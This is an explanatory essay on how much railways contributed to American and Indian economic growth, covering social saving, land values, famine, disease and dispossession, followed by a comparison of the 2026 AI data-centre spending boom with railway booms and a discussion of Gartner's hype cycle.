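Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize, objected that the switch from boats to trains proved that trains were cheaper, but not by how much. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, imagined a Chicago merchant who makes a profit of nine cents on each bushel of wheat. If shipping a bushel by rail costs two cents less, the merchant's profit rises by 22 per cent, which is reason enough to switch. But if every merchant switched, the country would save only 3.3 million dollars a year in an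 economy of about 12 billion.

Fogel's own measure was the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places by the next best means:

social saving = (cost per ton by the next best transport − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried by rail

Suppose a railway carries a million tons a year at 2 dollars a ton, and a canal would charge 5 dollars. The social saving is 3 million dollars a year. This figure is too high, because people would ship less at canal rates. If they sent only 600,000 tons by canal, they would lose 3 dollars on each of those tons, or 1.8 million. The other 400,000 tons were worth sending at 2 dollars but not at 5, so losing them might cost 1.50 dollars a ton on average, or 0.6 million. The true loss would be 2.4 million. Fogel accepted the exaggeration because if even an inflated figure turned out to be small, the railways could not have been indispensable.

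The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on what would have replaced them. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving on farm products sent from the Midwest to the East and South would have been more than a third of national income. But every major Midwestern market for these products was on navigable water, and shipping by boat cost less per mile than by rail. Boats were also slower, took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not use some routes for five months of the year. After allowing for all this, Fogel put the saving on this long-distance trade at about 1 per cent of national income.

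Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, extended the estimate to shorter journeys and other kinds of freight. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reports that the book put the total saving from railways in 1890 at no more than 4.7 per cent of national income. An economy growing at 4 per cent a year would make up the loss of that saving in about 14 months. Fogel also planned 5,000 miles of canals that would have been worth digging without railways, and checked the gradients along their routes.

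McClelland wrote in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History* that these conclusions "confused, if not dismayed" more conventional historians. Albert Fishlow made similar calculations for 1859 and found, also surprisingly, that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the social saving. They mostly ran where canals already worked well. The most valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons.

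Critics thought Fogel's method could overstate or understate the benefits of railways. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton showed that the estimated benefit of passenger trains falls by 45 per cent once the calculation accounts for people travelling less when fares rise. Paul David argued that the method missed much of the gain from freight, because cheap transport lets companies grow, and large companies can often produce more cheaply than small ones. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears could buy and stock goods on that scale only because it could deliver them across the country. David suggested that such gains might be ten times the social saving, but did not identify the industries that would have produced them.

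### The price of farmland

Half a century later, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, tried to measure the benefits through land values. A new line can help a county it never enters, for example by connecting that county's customers to a port, so comparing counties with and without a station would miss part of the effect. They therefore calculated each county's "market access", which is the sum of every other county's population, with less weight given to counties that are more expensive to trade with.

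They set the cost of moving a ton one mile at 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) later reused these rates in *Growth Off the Rails*. Loading a ton onto a train or boat cost another 50 cents. Wagons were so expensive that the distance to the nearest station or landing mattered more than the distance travelled by rail or water.

A farmer 25 miles from a river, whose market is 700 miles away by boat, would pay about 9.70 dollars to send a ton of wheat there. If a railway opens a station 10 miles from the farm, with a 500-mile line to the same market, the cost falls to about 5.96 dollars. At half a ton of wheat per acre, the farm earns 1.87 dollars more per acre each year. Farmers will compete for such land, and a buyer who wants an 8 per cent return could pay about 23 dollars more per acre. Because the supply of land is fixed, much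 of the benefit of cheap transport goes into higher land prices.

Donaldson and Hornbeck found that farmland became more valuable where market access improved. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the total value of American farmland by 60 per cent. The annual loss would have been only 3.2 per cent of national income, because farmland produced only a modest part of that income. This was fairly close to Fogel's estimate, though Donaldson and Hornbeck thought canals would have been a poor substitute for railways.

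### Firms that were too small

Both methods assume that the rest of the economy was already working efficiently. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped this assumption and got a much larger estimate.

Suppose a sawmill could spend one more dollar on logs, wages and machinery and sell the extra planks for $1.30. In a perfectly competitive market, it would keep growing until the last dollar it spent brought in only a dollar. A real mill may stop sooner because no bank will lend to it, or because it has few competitors and can charge more by producing less. Either way, it uses less labour, material and capital than would be best for society.

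When a railway reaches the town, distant builders start ordering planks. The mill spends another 10,000 dollars a year and takes in another 13,000, so the country gains 3,000 dollars a year on top of any saving on freight. The social saving leaves out this 3,000 dollars, and the railway earns only its usual charge for carrying the planks. The railway has led to more of an activity that was worth more than it cost. It has not removed the obstacle to the mill's growth, because the next dollar the mill spent would still bring in 1.30.

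Hornbeck and Rotemberg used manufacturing records from 1,802 counties between 1860 and 1880. Manufacturers spent about 80 cents for every dollar they took in, which suggested that an extra dollar of labour, materials or capital typically produced goods worth $1.20 to $1.33. In counties where market access grew unusually fast, factories expanded and so did the surplus of revenue over costs, mainly because new factories opened.

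They then used a model of trade and migration to estimate what would have happened to the whole country without railways. The lost productivity in 1890 would have been worth 26.7 per cent of national income, or 3.2 billion dollars a year. The railways had cost about 8.1 billion dollars to build and equip, including land. The table shows how these figures produce a social return of 48 per cent.

| Gain in 1890 | Million dollars | Share of what the railways cost |
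|---|---|---|
| Railways' own return | 285 | 3.5% |
| Yearly value of dearer farmland | 414 | 5.1% |
| Growth of producers that were too small | 3,204 | 39.5% |
| Total | 3,903 | 48% |

The private return was therefore 3.5 per cent, and investors received only 7 per cent of the total gain. The gap between the two returns is much wider than it was for the toll bridge in the first section.

The result also reverses one of the objections to Fogel, that the social saving exaggerates the gain from cheaper transport if people respond strongly to it. Rotemberg points out in *Railroads and the Rise of American Manufacturing* that where businesses are too small, a stronger response makes the gain larger, because it leads to more production that is worth more than it costs.

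The 48 per cent figure depends on a bold assumption about migration. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed that, without railways, people would have left the United States or never come, until the remaining workers were as well off as workers really were in 1890. The population would have been 66 per cent smaller. On this assumption, the railways made the economy much larger but did not raise the average worker's standard of living.

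If the population had stayed the same, productivity would have fallen by 5.5 per cent, but workers' real wages would have fallen by about a third. Adding Fogel's lower estimate of the freight saving, 2.7 per cent of national income, and the railways' own profits gives a social return of roughly 16 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the actual effect would have been somewhere between the two cases. Even 16 per cent is more than four times the owners' return, so the case for a large spillover does not depend on the highest estimate.

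The model also assumes that farms and other businesses were held back as much as factories were. If only factories were held back, the estimated loss without railways falls from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent. The model measures the total gain but not how it was shared.

### Rate regulation

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, after years of complaints that railways overcharged farmers in places with only one line and gave secret discounts to large customers. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned such discounts and created a commission to enforce the rules. It also barred railways from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same route under similar conditions.

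The owners' share of 7 per cent was for 1890, too early for the Act to have kept it down. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, writes that regulation did not become effective until nearly two decades after 1887. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906.

Competition partly explains why railways didn't capture more of their customers' gains, since the overbuilding described in the last section left many towns with a choice of lines. Railways also knew little about their customers' profits. Suppose a railway lets a farmer earn 500 dollars a year more before freight charges, and carrying the crop costs the company 100 dollars. If it charges 120, the farmer keeps 380. A monopolist who could read the farmer's accounts might charge 490 and leave him 10. Railways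 generally charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who got more for the same weight of crop kept the extra money. To earn that money by running farms themselves, railways would have needed quite different skills.

Regulation probably mattered more later, when competition was weaker. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage. High rates would have transferred money from farmers to shareholders and also made some trade unprofitable. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that doubling rail rates in 1890 would have lowered national productivity by 8.7 per cent, about a third of the loss from having no railways. A rule that prevented such an increase would have protected much of the railways' value to society.

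Rates can also be too low. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 regulators refused rate increases the railways needed, leaving them with too little investment. Low rates benefit customers only while the railway can still afford to maintain and improve its track.

### Famine and disease

Income doesn't fully measure whether people were better off. In colonial India, the railways may also have affected whether people survived a drought. Famines there killed an estimated 15 to 30 million people between 1875 and 1919, while the British were building most of the network. British officials were reluctant to provide relief and expected trade to move food to hungry districts. Mahatma Gandhi believed that railways made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain and it went wherever the price was highest.

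Both views are plausible. Suppose drought halves a district's harvest. Without a railway, the price of grain might double. A farmer who sells grain would then earn as much as before, but a labourer could not buy enough food. With a railway, traders bring in grain and the price hardly rises. The labourer can afford to eat if he still has work, but the farmer earns about half as much because he has half as much grain to sell. In a good year, traders may also use the railway to take away grain that the district would once have stored.

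In *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, Burgess and Donaldson (2010) tested whether the link between low rainfall and famine weakened after the railway reached 125 Indian districts under direct British rule. They used a published history of Indian famines to grade each district every year from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe famine), then compared the grades with rainfall. Low rainfall was strongly associated with famine before the railway arrived, and the association was more than 80 per cent weaker afterwards.

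The result held when they allowed for the effect of rainfall changing steadily over time anyway. It is fairly good evidence against Gandhi's view, though Burgess and Donaldson called their analysis preliminary, and a historian's description of a famine is a rougher measure than a count of deaths. It also doesn't show whether the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. Irrigation, for example, can sometimes save a crop, so that less food has to be brought in by rail. Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads* gives 1902 figures of 226 million pounds spent on Indian railways and 24 million on irrigation.

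The railways also made many Indian farmers richer. Before 1870, bullocks hauled freight about 20 miles a day, while trains could carry it up to 400, according to an MIT article republished by Architexturez. Donaldson, in *Railroads and the Raj*, estimated that a railway raised a district's real farm income by 18 per cent, revised to 16 per cent in the published version. Districts where officials had surveyed lines but never built them saw no such gain, so it is less likely that the government had simply chosen districts that were about to prosper. But Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, found that neighbouring districts without a railway became worse off.

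Trains carried infections as well as food. In *The Engine and the Reaper* (2017), the economic historian John Tang found that death rates in late nineteenth-century Japan rose in regions that gained railway access. Tang attributed more than 5 per cent of average mortality to the railways, and found that they spread influenza and tuberculosis in particular.

Ariell Zimran found a similar harm in the rural United States, in *Transportation and Health in the Antebellum United States* (2020). Childhood illness and poor nutrition stunt growth, so Zimran used adult height as a measure of early health. People born between 1820 and 1847 in counties with better market access grew up shorter. A large improvement in access (one standard deviation) reduced average height by 0.10 to 0.29 inches, and better transport explained between a quarter and two thirds of the decline in height over the period. This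 was probably because trade led more people to live close together, which helped disease spread. Much of the new transport in those years was by canal and steamboat, so the result is evidence about the health effects of trade more than about those of railways in particular.

The Indian and Japanese findings are compatible, since a railway can both prevent deaths from hunger and cause deaths from tuberculosis. Nobody has added up the two effects for a single country. The extra income from trade could eventually help pay for clean water and sewers, but the people who fell ill first may not have lived to benefit.

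### Native American land

Most of the American estimates leave out the Native Americans who lost their land. In the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, Congress promised to "extinguish as rapidly as may be the Indian titles" to the land it was granting for the first line to the Pacific. Soldiers protected the construction crews, and the companies sold granted land to settlers.

Railways also helped hunters destroy the bison, which many peoples of the Great Plains depended on for food, clothing and shelter. Trains brought the hunters west and carried the hides to eastern tanneries. Tens of millions of bison once lived in North America, but by the late 1880s only about a thousand were left.

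In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains*, the economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones traced the consequences for the peoples who relied on bison. These peoples had been among the tallest in the world, but the generations born after the slaughter had no height advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher among them than among Native nations that had never relied on bison. Their incomes are still about a quarter lower.

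The gains in land values don't account for these losses. If a railway makes an acre worth 20 dollars to a settler, Donaldson and Hornbeck's method counts a gain of 20 dollars. If the government took that acre from a Lakota family who hunted on it, the family's loss should be subtracted, but no market price recorded that loss, which may have been greater than 20 dollars.

The dispossession of Native people began before the railways. In the 1830s, when the country had hardly any railways, the government forced tens of thousands of Native people out of the Southeast. On the plains, railways later made settlement, hunting and military campaigns much faster, which left the people living there less time to adapt or negotiate.

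### Were the western lines built too early?

Richard White, the historian quoted in the first section, argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that companies built many of the long western lines well before anyone needed them, and that this led to corruption, financial crises, environmental damage and harm to Native peoples. He does not argue that the West should never have had railways.

White told Thompson that the government had backed the first line to the Pacific to keep California in the Union during the Civil War, but that the war ended long before the line was finished. Congress had doubled the subsidies in 1864 to get construction started. The promoters were good at getting subsidies and loans but knew very little about running railways. Settlers could find little to produce in much of Utah, Nevada and the western plains, while those further east grew so much that they flooded the market.

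Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated how productive the country would have been in 1890 if it had stopped building railways at various earlier dates, which allows a partial test of this argument. The table combines their estimates with official figures for railway mileage.

| Lines opened | Miles added | Gain in 1890 (% of national income) | Gain per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1850 | 9,000 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
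| 1850s | 21,600 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 1860s | 22,300 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| 1870s | 40,300 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 1880s | 70,300 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The lines of the 1880s made up over 40 per cent of the network but contributed only about a tenth of the gain. Their contribution, 2.6 per cent of national income, was still about 310 million dollars a year. If these lines cost as much per mile as the rest of the network, that was a return of about 9 per cent, a little above the 8 per cent that mortgages typically paid. But the 9 per cent figure depends on the generous assumption about migration. If the population had stayed the same and the gain had shrunk in proportion, the return would have been nearer 2 per cent, before counting cheaper freight and the railways' profits. The newest lines were therefore a doubtful investment for society as a whole, although the table covers the entire country and some lines were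 surely much better than others.

A good return in 1890 also would not prove that a company had built a line at the right time. Suppose a line costs 10 million dollars and the interest rate is 6 per cent, so each year of delay saves 600,000 dollars in interest. If the line would bring society benefits of only 200,000 dollars in 1870, rising to 600,000 by 1885, the country should wait until 1885, however valuable the line later becomes. Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared the railways of 1890 with having fewer railways or none, while White compares them with the same railways built later, so both can be right.

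The best reply to White is that traffic may never arrive unless somebody builds the railway first. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) supports this for the Midwest in the 1850s, where railways accounted for at least a quarter, and possibly two thirds or more, of the increase in land ready for cultivation.

Fogel's 1960 book about the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first line to the Pacific, was subtitled *A Case in Premature Enterprise*. By "premature" he meant that private investors would not have risked their money on the line without government help, but he still concluded that it had been worth building for society. That is a strong argument for a subsidy, though not for the terms Congress offered, which let the promoters take profits while others bore the risk.

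White's argument is weakest in the Midwest, which had fertile soil, enough rain and large markets within reach. It is much stronger for the dry country further west, and for companies that built a second or third line across it when the first had little to carry. Those lines also added to the debts behind the crashes of 1873 and 1893, in which many people lost their jobs and savings, including people who had never bought a railway bond.

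## Is the AI building boom following the railway pattern?

Most people who compare AI with the railways are predicting a crash. Whether one comes, and what it would leave behind, depends on how much companies spend, where the money comes from, whether customers pay, how long the equipment lasts and who profits from its use. Figures from late 2026 allow a comparison on each point.

### Size

Four companies account for much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their plans for capital spending in 2026, meaning money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Amazon plans to spend about 220 billion dollars, Google's parent company Alphabet 195–205 billion, Microsoft 170 billion, and Facebook's owner Meta 135–145 billion. The total is 720–740 billion dollars, or about 2.3 per cent of America's annual GDP of roughly 32 trillion.

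| Boom | Spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% |
| American railways, early 1870s peak | nearly 5% |
| American railways, average for the 1870s and 1880s | about 2.5% |
| Four technology companies, 2024 | about 0.9% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 plans | about 2.3% |

By Ahamed's figures for American railways, AI spending has nearly reached the railways' average but only about half their peak. AI spending has grown very quickly, whereas the railways sustained their average for two decades. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 3 per cent of GDP.

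The 2.3 per cent figure is rough, because it is worldwide spending divided by American GDP. If a quarter of the money went on data centres abroad, the figure would be 1.7 per cent. Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon spent 78.7 billion dollars in the third quarter, of which 51.1 billion went to AWS, the cloud division that rents computing power to other companies. Much of the rest supported its shops and deliveries.

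On the other hand, the total leaves out other builders, such as Oracle and SpaceX, and some projects that the four companies have arranged for others to finance. Meta, for example, is financing only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. It will rent them once they are finished, from 2028 and 2029.

### From profits to debt

Until recently the AI boom looked safer than the railway booms because big companies were paying for it out of their profits, but that has begun to change. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

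Alphabet's free cash flow was minus 9.1 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Meta's was minus 2.1 billion, and its shares fell 7 per cent after the results, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives Amazon's figure as minus 33.5 billion. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow. Alphabet also sold 28.7 billion dollars of bonds and 12.4 billion of stock, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

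Ahamed had warned in June that companies were turning to debt. Each company keeps spending, even if it knows the industry as a whole is overbuilding, because it thinks the prize for winning is so large. Many data centres now depend on bonds, loans from private investment funds, or separate companies set up to borrow for a single project. War in the Middle East has made long-term borrowing more expensive and may reduce investment from the region. Ahamed fears that in these conditions it would take little to frighten investors as badly as the failure of Jay Cooke's bank did in 1873, and thinks one of the original AI start-ups could run out of money.

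Defenders of the spending reply that these companies earn large profits from other businesses. Alphabet earned a profit of 26.2 billion dollars in the same quarter. Cash from its operations, about 42 billion dollars, covered 82 per cent of its capital spending, while the American railways relied mostly on bonds. A European fine of 5.2 billion dollars and the cost of stocking up on chips it plans to sell also reduced Alphabet's cash flow. If Alphabet had cut its capital spending by a fifth, its free cash flow would have been positive. A railway with a half-built line couldn't save itself by cutting spending, because it would earn very little until it finished the line.

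But Alphabet has less freedom to cut back than this suggests. It has already committed to 924 billion dollars of future purchases, including computing capacity, equipment and energy. At the third-quarter rate, its operations would take about five and a half years to produce that much cash. 王 reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects six of the biggest builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

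OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has no older business to fall back on. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss in the last quarter at 13.5 billion dollars. OpenAI expects to use 45 billion dollars of cash this year and has about 130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI has agreed to buy about 750 billion dollars of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly 190 billion dollars a year, almost four times its current annual revenue. OpenAI has also struggled to complete a 20 billion dollar fundraising round, even after lowering its target. Still, Cooke's position in 1873 was worse, because his bank had lent the railway money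 that depositors could withdraw at any time. OpenAI's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't demand their money back from the company.

If a large AI company did fail, the damage would spread to its suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in AI companies that are also major customers of their clouds, much as equipment makers in the fibre boom lent to their own customers. Microsoft reports 677 billion dollars of signed orders, but it will collect that money only if its customers can pay. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 per cent in a day in December when news broke that OpenAI's revenue was flat, although worries about the chipmaker Nvidia were also pulling the market down.

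The AI boom's finances are therefore becoming more like those of the American railways, but they are still quite different. The four big companies could probably survive a crash, though their shareholders might lose a great deal. The companies that have promised to spend money they have not yet earned are much more at risk.

### Are customers paying?

The British railways of the 1840s and the fibre networks of the 1990s failed their investors because too few customers paid to use them. AI companies have far more revenue than they did a year ago. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

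Growth at this speed is hard to sustain. Anthropic took in 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter, 11.6 billion in the second and 17 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth slowed from almost 150 per cent to less than 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up by the end of the year. The company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) did reach 81 billion dollars. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, noted that the company had warned in the same filing that growth might slow sharply.

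OpenAI's revenue growth has already stalled. Its annualised revenue was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its own target. Forlini (2026) cautions in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualised revenue is an informal measure, which a company may base on a quarter, a month or a single day. Two months of flat revenue at one company don't show that overall demand for AI has stopped growing, especially when customers disliked the company's latest model and could buy a rival's.

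The cloud businesses give a broader picture because they sell to thousands of companies. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39 per cent at AWS, 48 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 per cent at Google Cloud. The three businesses together took in about 110 billion dollars, 56 per cent more than a year before. The capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta grew by 84 per cent over the same period. Some gap is normal when building speeds up, since a company pays for a data centre before it can rent it out. But if spending kept growing faster than revenue for several years, the industry would resemble the British railways, whose track grew much faster than their receipts.

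There is little sign so far of the idle capacity that followed the fibre boom, when most of the new strands lay unused. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, not because it lacked customers, and it expects Azure to grow slightly faster in the next quarter.

Anthropic's accounts also point to strong demand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) compares the company's revenue with its spending on computing power. For every dollar it spent on computing, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue per mile on the British railways, by contrast, fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848. Anthropic produced about 3.5 billion dollars of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, although its official accounts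 show a loss of 80 billion dollars, mostly from a non-cash accounting adjustment.

Heavy use of today's computers doesn't guarantee customers for those under construction. Anthropic's S-1 filing lists seven contracts for computing power and equipment worth $630 billion. The company can't cancel 70 per cent of this, or about $441 billion, which equals roughly five and a half years of its annualised revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Railways that had borrowed heavily also had fixed commitments without guaranteed customers.

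Share prices could also collapse even if the computers stay in heavy use. Anthropic's sale of shares in November raised a record 81.3 billion dollars, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors valued the company at about 1.75 trillion dollars at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than 21 times its annualised revenue. If profit were a tenth of revenue, roughly the company's adjusted margin in the first half of the year, the valuation would equal more than 200 years of profit. The buyers clearly expect much higher revenue or margins. They could lose a lot of money even if growth only slowed to a rate that would be high for most companies.

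### What would a crash leave behind?

When railways and telephone carriers failed, the public kept the track and the fibre. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, thinks an AI crash would leave much less. Kshirsagar estimates that the chips in AI data centres are useful for one to three years, because they wear out under constant heavy use and better chips soon replace them. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. Kshirsagar argues that if a crash in 2027 left a bankrupt company with a building full of two-year-old chips, a new competitor could not do much with them against rivals running the latest ones.

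The companies assume a longer life in their accounts. They spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Alphabet uses six years for servers and networking equipment, and between seven and 40 for data centres. In the third quarter, it spent up to 33 billion dollars on servers and networking, about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure. Spread over six years, that is 5.6 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, it would be 11 billion a year, and Alphabet's future profits would be lower by the difference. Six years is the company's own estimate, and the chips may not last that long.

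Rental prices are a better test, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. In November 2025 Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told CNBC that the company's chips from 2020 were fully booked, and that a new customer had rented a batch from 2022 at 95 per cent of the original price. If this is typical, three years is too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. But Intrator has an interest in saying that old chips hold their value. They also fetch good prices when computing power is scarce, and it would not be scarce just after a crash.

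Even then, some old chips would be worth using. Suppose a company borrows 30,000 dollars at 10 per cent to buy a chip that costs 50 cents an hour to run and rents for 2 dollars an hour. At 8,000 hours a year, the chip earns 12,000 dollars after running costs, enough to pay off the loan in about three years. After a crash, the rent falls to 80 cents and the chip earns only 2,400 dollars a year, less than the 3,000 dollars of interest, so the company goes bankrupt. A new owner who buys the chip for 4,000 dollars gets the money back in 20 months and can keep renting it out cheaply, like the new owner of the toll bridge in the first section.

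An old chip is worth running only until a newer one can do the same work for less than 50 cents an hour. After that it is scrap, even if it still works. A crash might delay this, because chipmakers would have fewer customers and less money to develop new designs. Hospitals, universities and small companies could then get a few years of cheap computing from the old chips, far less than the decades of use that farmers got from a bankrupt railway.

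The buildings and power supplies would last longer. If the other three companies divided their spending as Alphabet does, about 250 billion dollars of this year's total would go on data centres rather than the machines inside them. That may be too high, because Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. The longer-lasting parts include cooling systems and connections to the electricity grid. A new owner could fill an empty data centre with new machines, or a town could use its power lines for something else. But some of the power comes from new gas plants, which would harm the climate if they kept running after a crash.

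A railway company that stopped building in 1850 could still run trains in 1870 if it maintained its track, but an AI company that stopped buying chips would have outdated computers within a few years. The railway comparison is therefore weakest on how long the assets last, even if Kshirsagar's figure of one to three years is too low.

### Who keeps the gains?

Railway owners received only a small share of the benefits they created, partly because they charged by weight and distance and knew little about their customers' profits. Kshirsagar argues that AI companies are better placed to keep the gains. They charge by use, no regulator limits their rates, and they can see from that use which of their customers' products are succeeding. They can also make such products themselves. Microsoft and Google already sell office software, whereas railways could not take up farming.

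For example, a start-up might build a tool that checks contracts for small businesses. It charges each customer 100 dollars a month and pays 20 dollars of that to the AI company whose model reads the contracts. The AI company sees the account growing quickly and launches its own contract checker for 60 dollars. Because running the model costs it only 5 dollars per customer, it can make a profit at prices that would ruin the start-up. Kshirsagar contrasts this with ordinary cloud services. Netflix ran its own software on the servers it rented from Amazon, but a business that rents an AI model depends on that model for much of what its product does.

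The customers in this example are better off at first, since they pay 60 dollars instead of 100. They lose out later if the AI company drives away its competitors and raises the price to 150, so the most important factor is whether customers can go elsewhere. Charging by use is less of a threat than it sounds, because if every customer pays the same rate, a law firm that earns 10,000 dollars from an answer pays no more for it than a student who earns nothing.

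Customers can currently leave one AI company for another. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, but its revenue still stopped growing when a single model disappointed people. Customers' freedom to leave makes Anthropic's contracts risky for its investors, but it also protects the customers. Kshirsagar described Anthropic as tied to Amazon, but it now also buys computing power from Microsoft and SpaceX and has begun to buy some of its own chips.

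Open-weight models limit prices further. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying the makers or showing them how it is used. Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, in December. Kshirsagar sees such models as the main hope of spreading the gains, and suggests that they could be the equivalent of abandoned railway track after a crash. A published model becomes dated but doesn't wear out, and it could run on the cheap second-hand chips.

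This protection may not last. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and a company may stop giving its models away once it no longer needs to attract users. The American railways also competed fiercely before a few financial groups took control of most of them. A crash could speed up similar consolidation in AI by leaving only the companies with the largest profits from other businesses. Anthropic's rising revenue per dollar of computing may be an early sign that sellers can keep more of the gains, or its models may just have become cheaper to run.

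If Kshirsagar is right, the AI boom could reverse the railway pattern. The companies might earn enough to justify their spending and avoid a crash, while the public gets less than it got from the railways. In late 2026, the AI industry looks more like the railways in their competitive years, with customers keeping much of the benefit, but that could change.

### What a crash or a boom would prove

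The AI building boom most resembles the railway boom in the size of the spending and in how each company builds because its rivals are building. The comparison is also a useful warning about debt, but it gives little reason to expect that the public will be left with something as durable as railway track.

A crash would also be weak evidence about whether AI is useful. EconoFact describes a possible ending in which the technology brings real gains but the companies that sell it can't turn them into enough profit. That could happen if several companies offered equally good models and competed until prices barely covered the cost of electricity. The companies would be unable to repay their debts and their shares would collapse, but a clinic or a small business would get the same help as before for less money.

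High profits would be equally weak evidence that AI was helping society. 王 notes that Meta's return on AI comes mainly from more effective advertising. If better-aimed adverts persuade a thousand people to buy their shoes from one shop instead of another, Meta can charge the first shop more, and the second may have to advertise more to win those customers back. Meta's revenue then rises even though nobody has better shoes.

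## Do new technologies follow a cycle of hype and disappointment?

People who expect AI shares to crash often add that the technology will recover afterwards, as railways and the internet did. In The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), the economics commentator Noah Smith predicted that companies would spend heavily on AI infrastructure, that a crash would follow when customers found they had little idea what to do with it, and that the industry would then slowly recover. Many people in the technology industry think most new technologies follow a similar pattern, which they call the hype cycle, after a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995.

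### Gartner's curve

Gartner advises companies on which technologies to buy. According to Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the hype cycle curve from a graph in a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful, but he did not assume that every technology would eventually become useful.

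The curve shows how much attention a technology gets as it matures. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, described five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Products and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention | Usually only laboratory prototypes |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Publicity and the number of suppliers grow, while most companies just watch | Expensive first products, with almost no adoption |
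| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press turns hostile, and suppliers merge or close | Better products, but adoption below 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | More companies learn what the technology is good for | Second and third versions, with adoption rising towards 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Most people accept that the benefits are real | Products that work out of the box, with adoption above 30% and rising fast |

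Gartner concluded that its clients should not buy a technology because it is fashionable, or ignore one because it has gone out of fashion. That is sensible advice even if the curve is wrong.

To be testable, the curve would have to rule out some outcomes. Gartner would need to list technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, measure expectations in a way others could repeat, and say how long each stage should last. A technology that skipped the trough, or never left it, would then be evidence against the curve.

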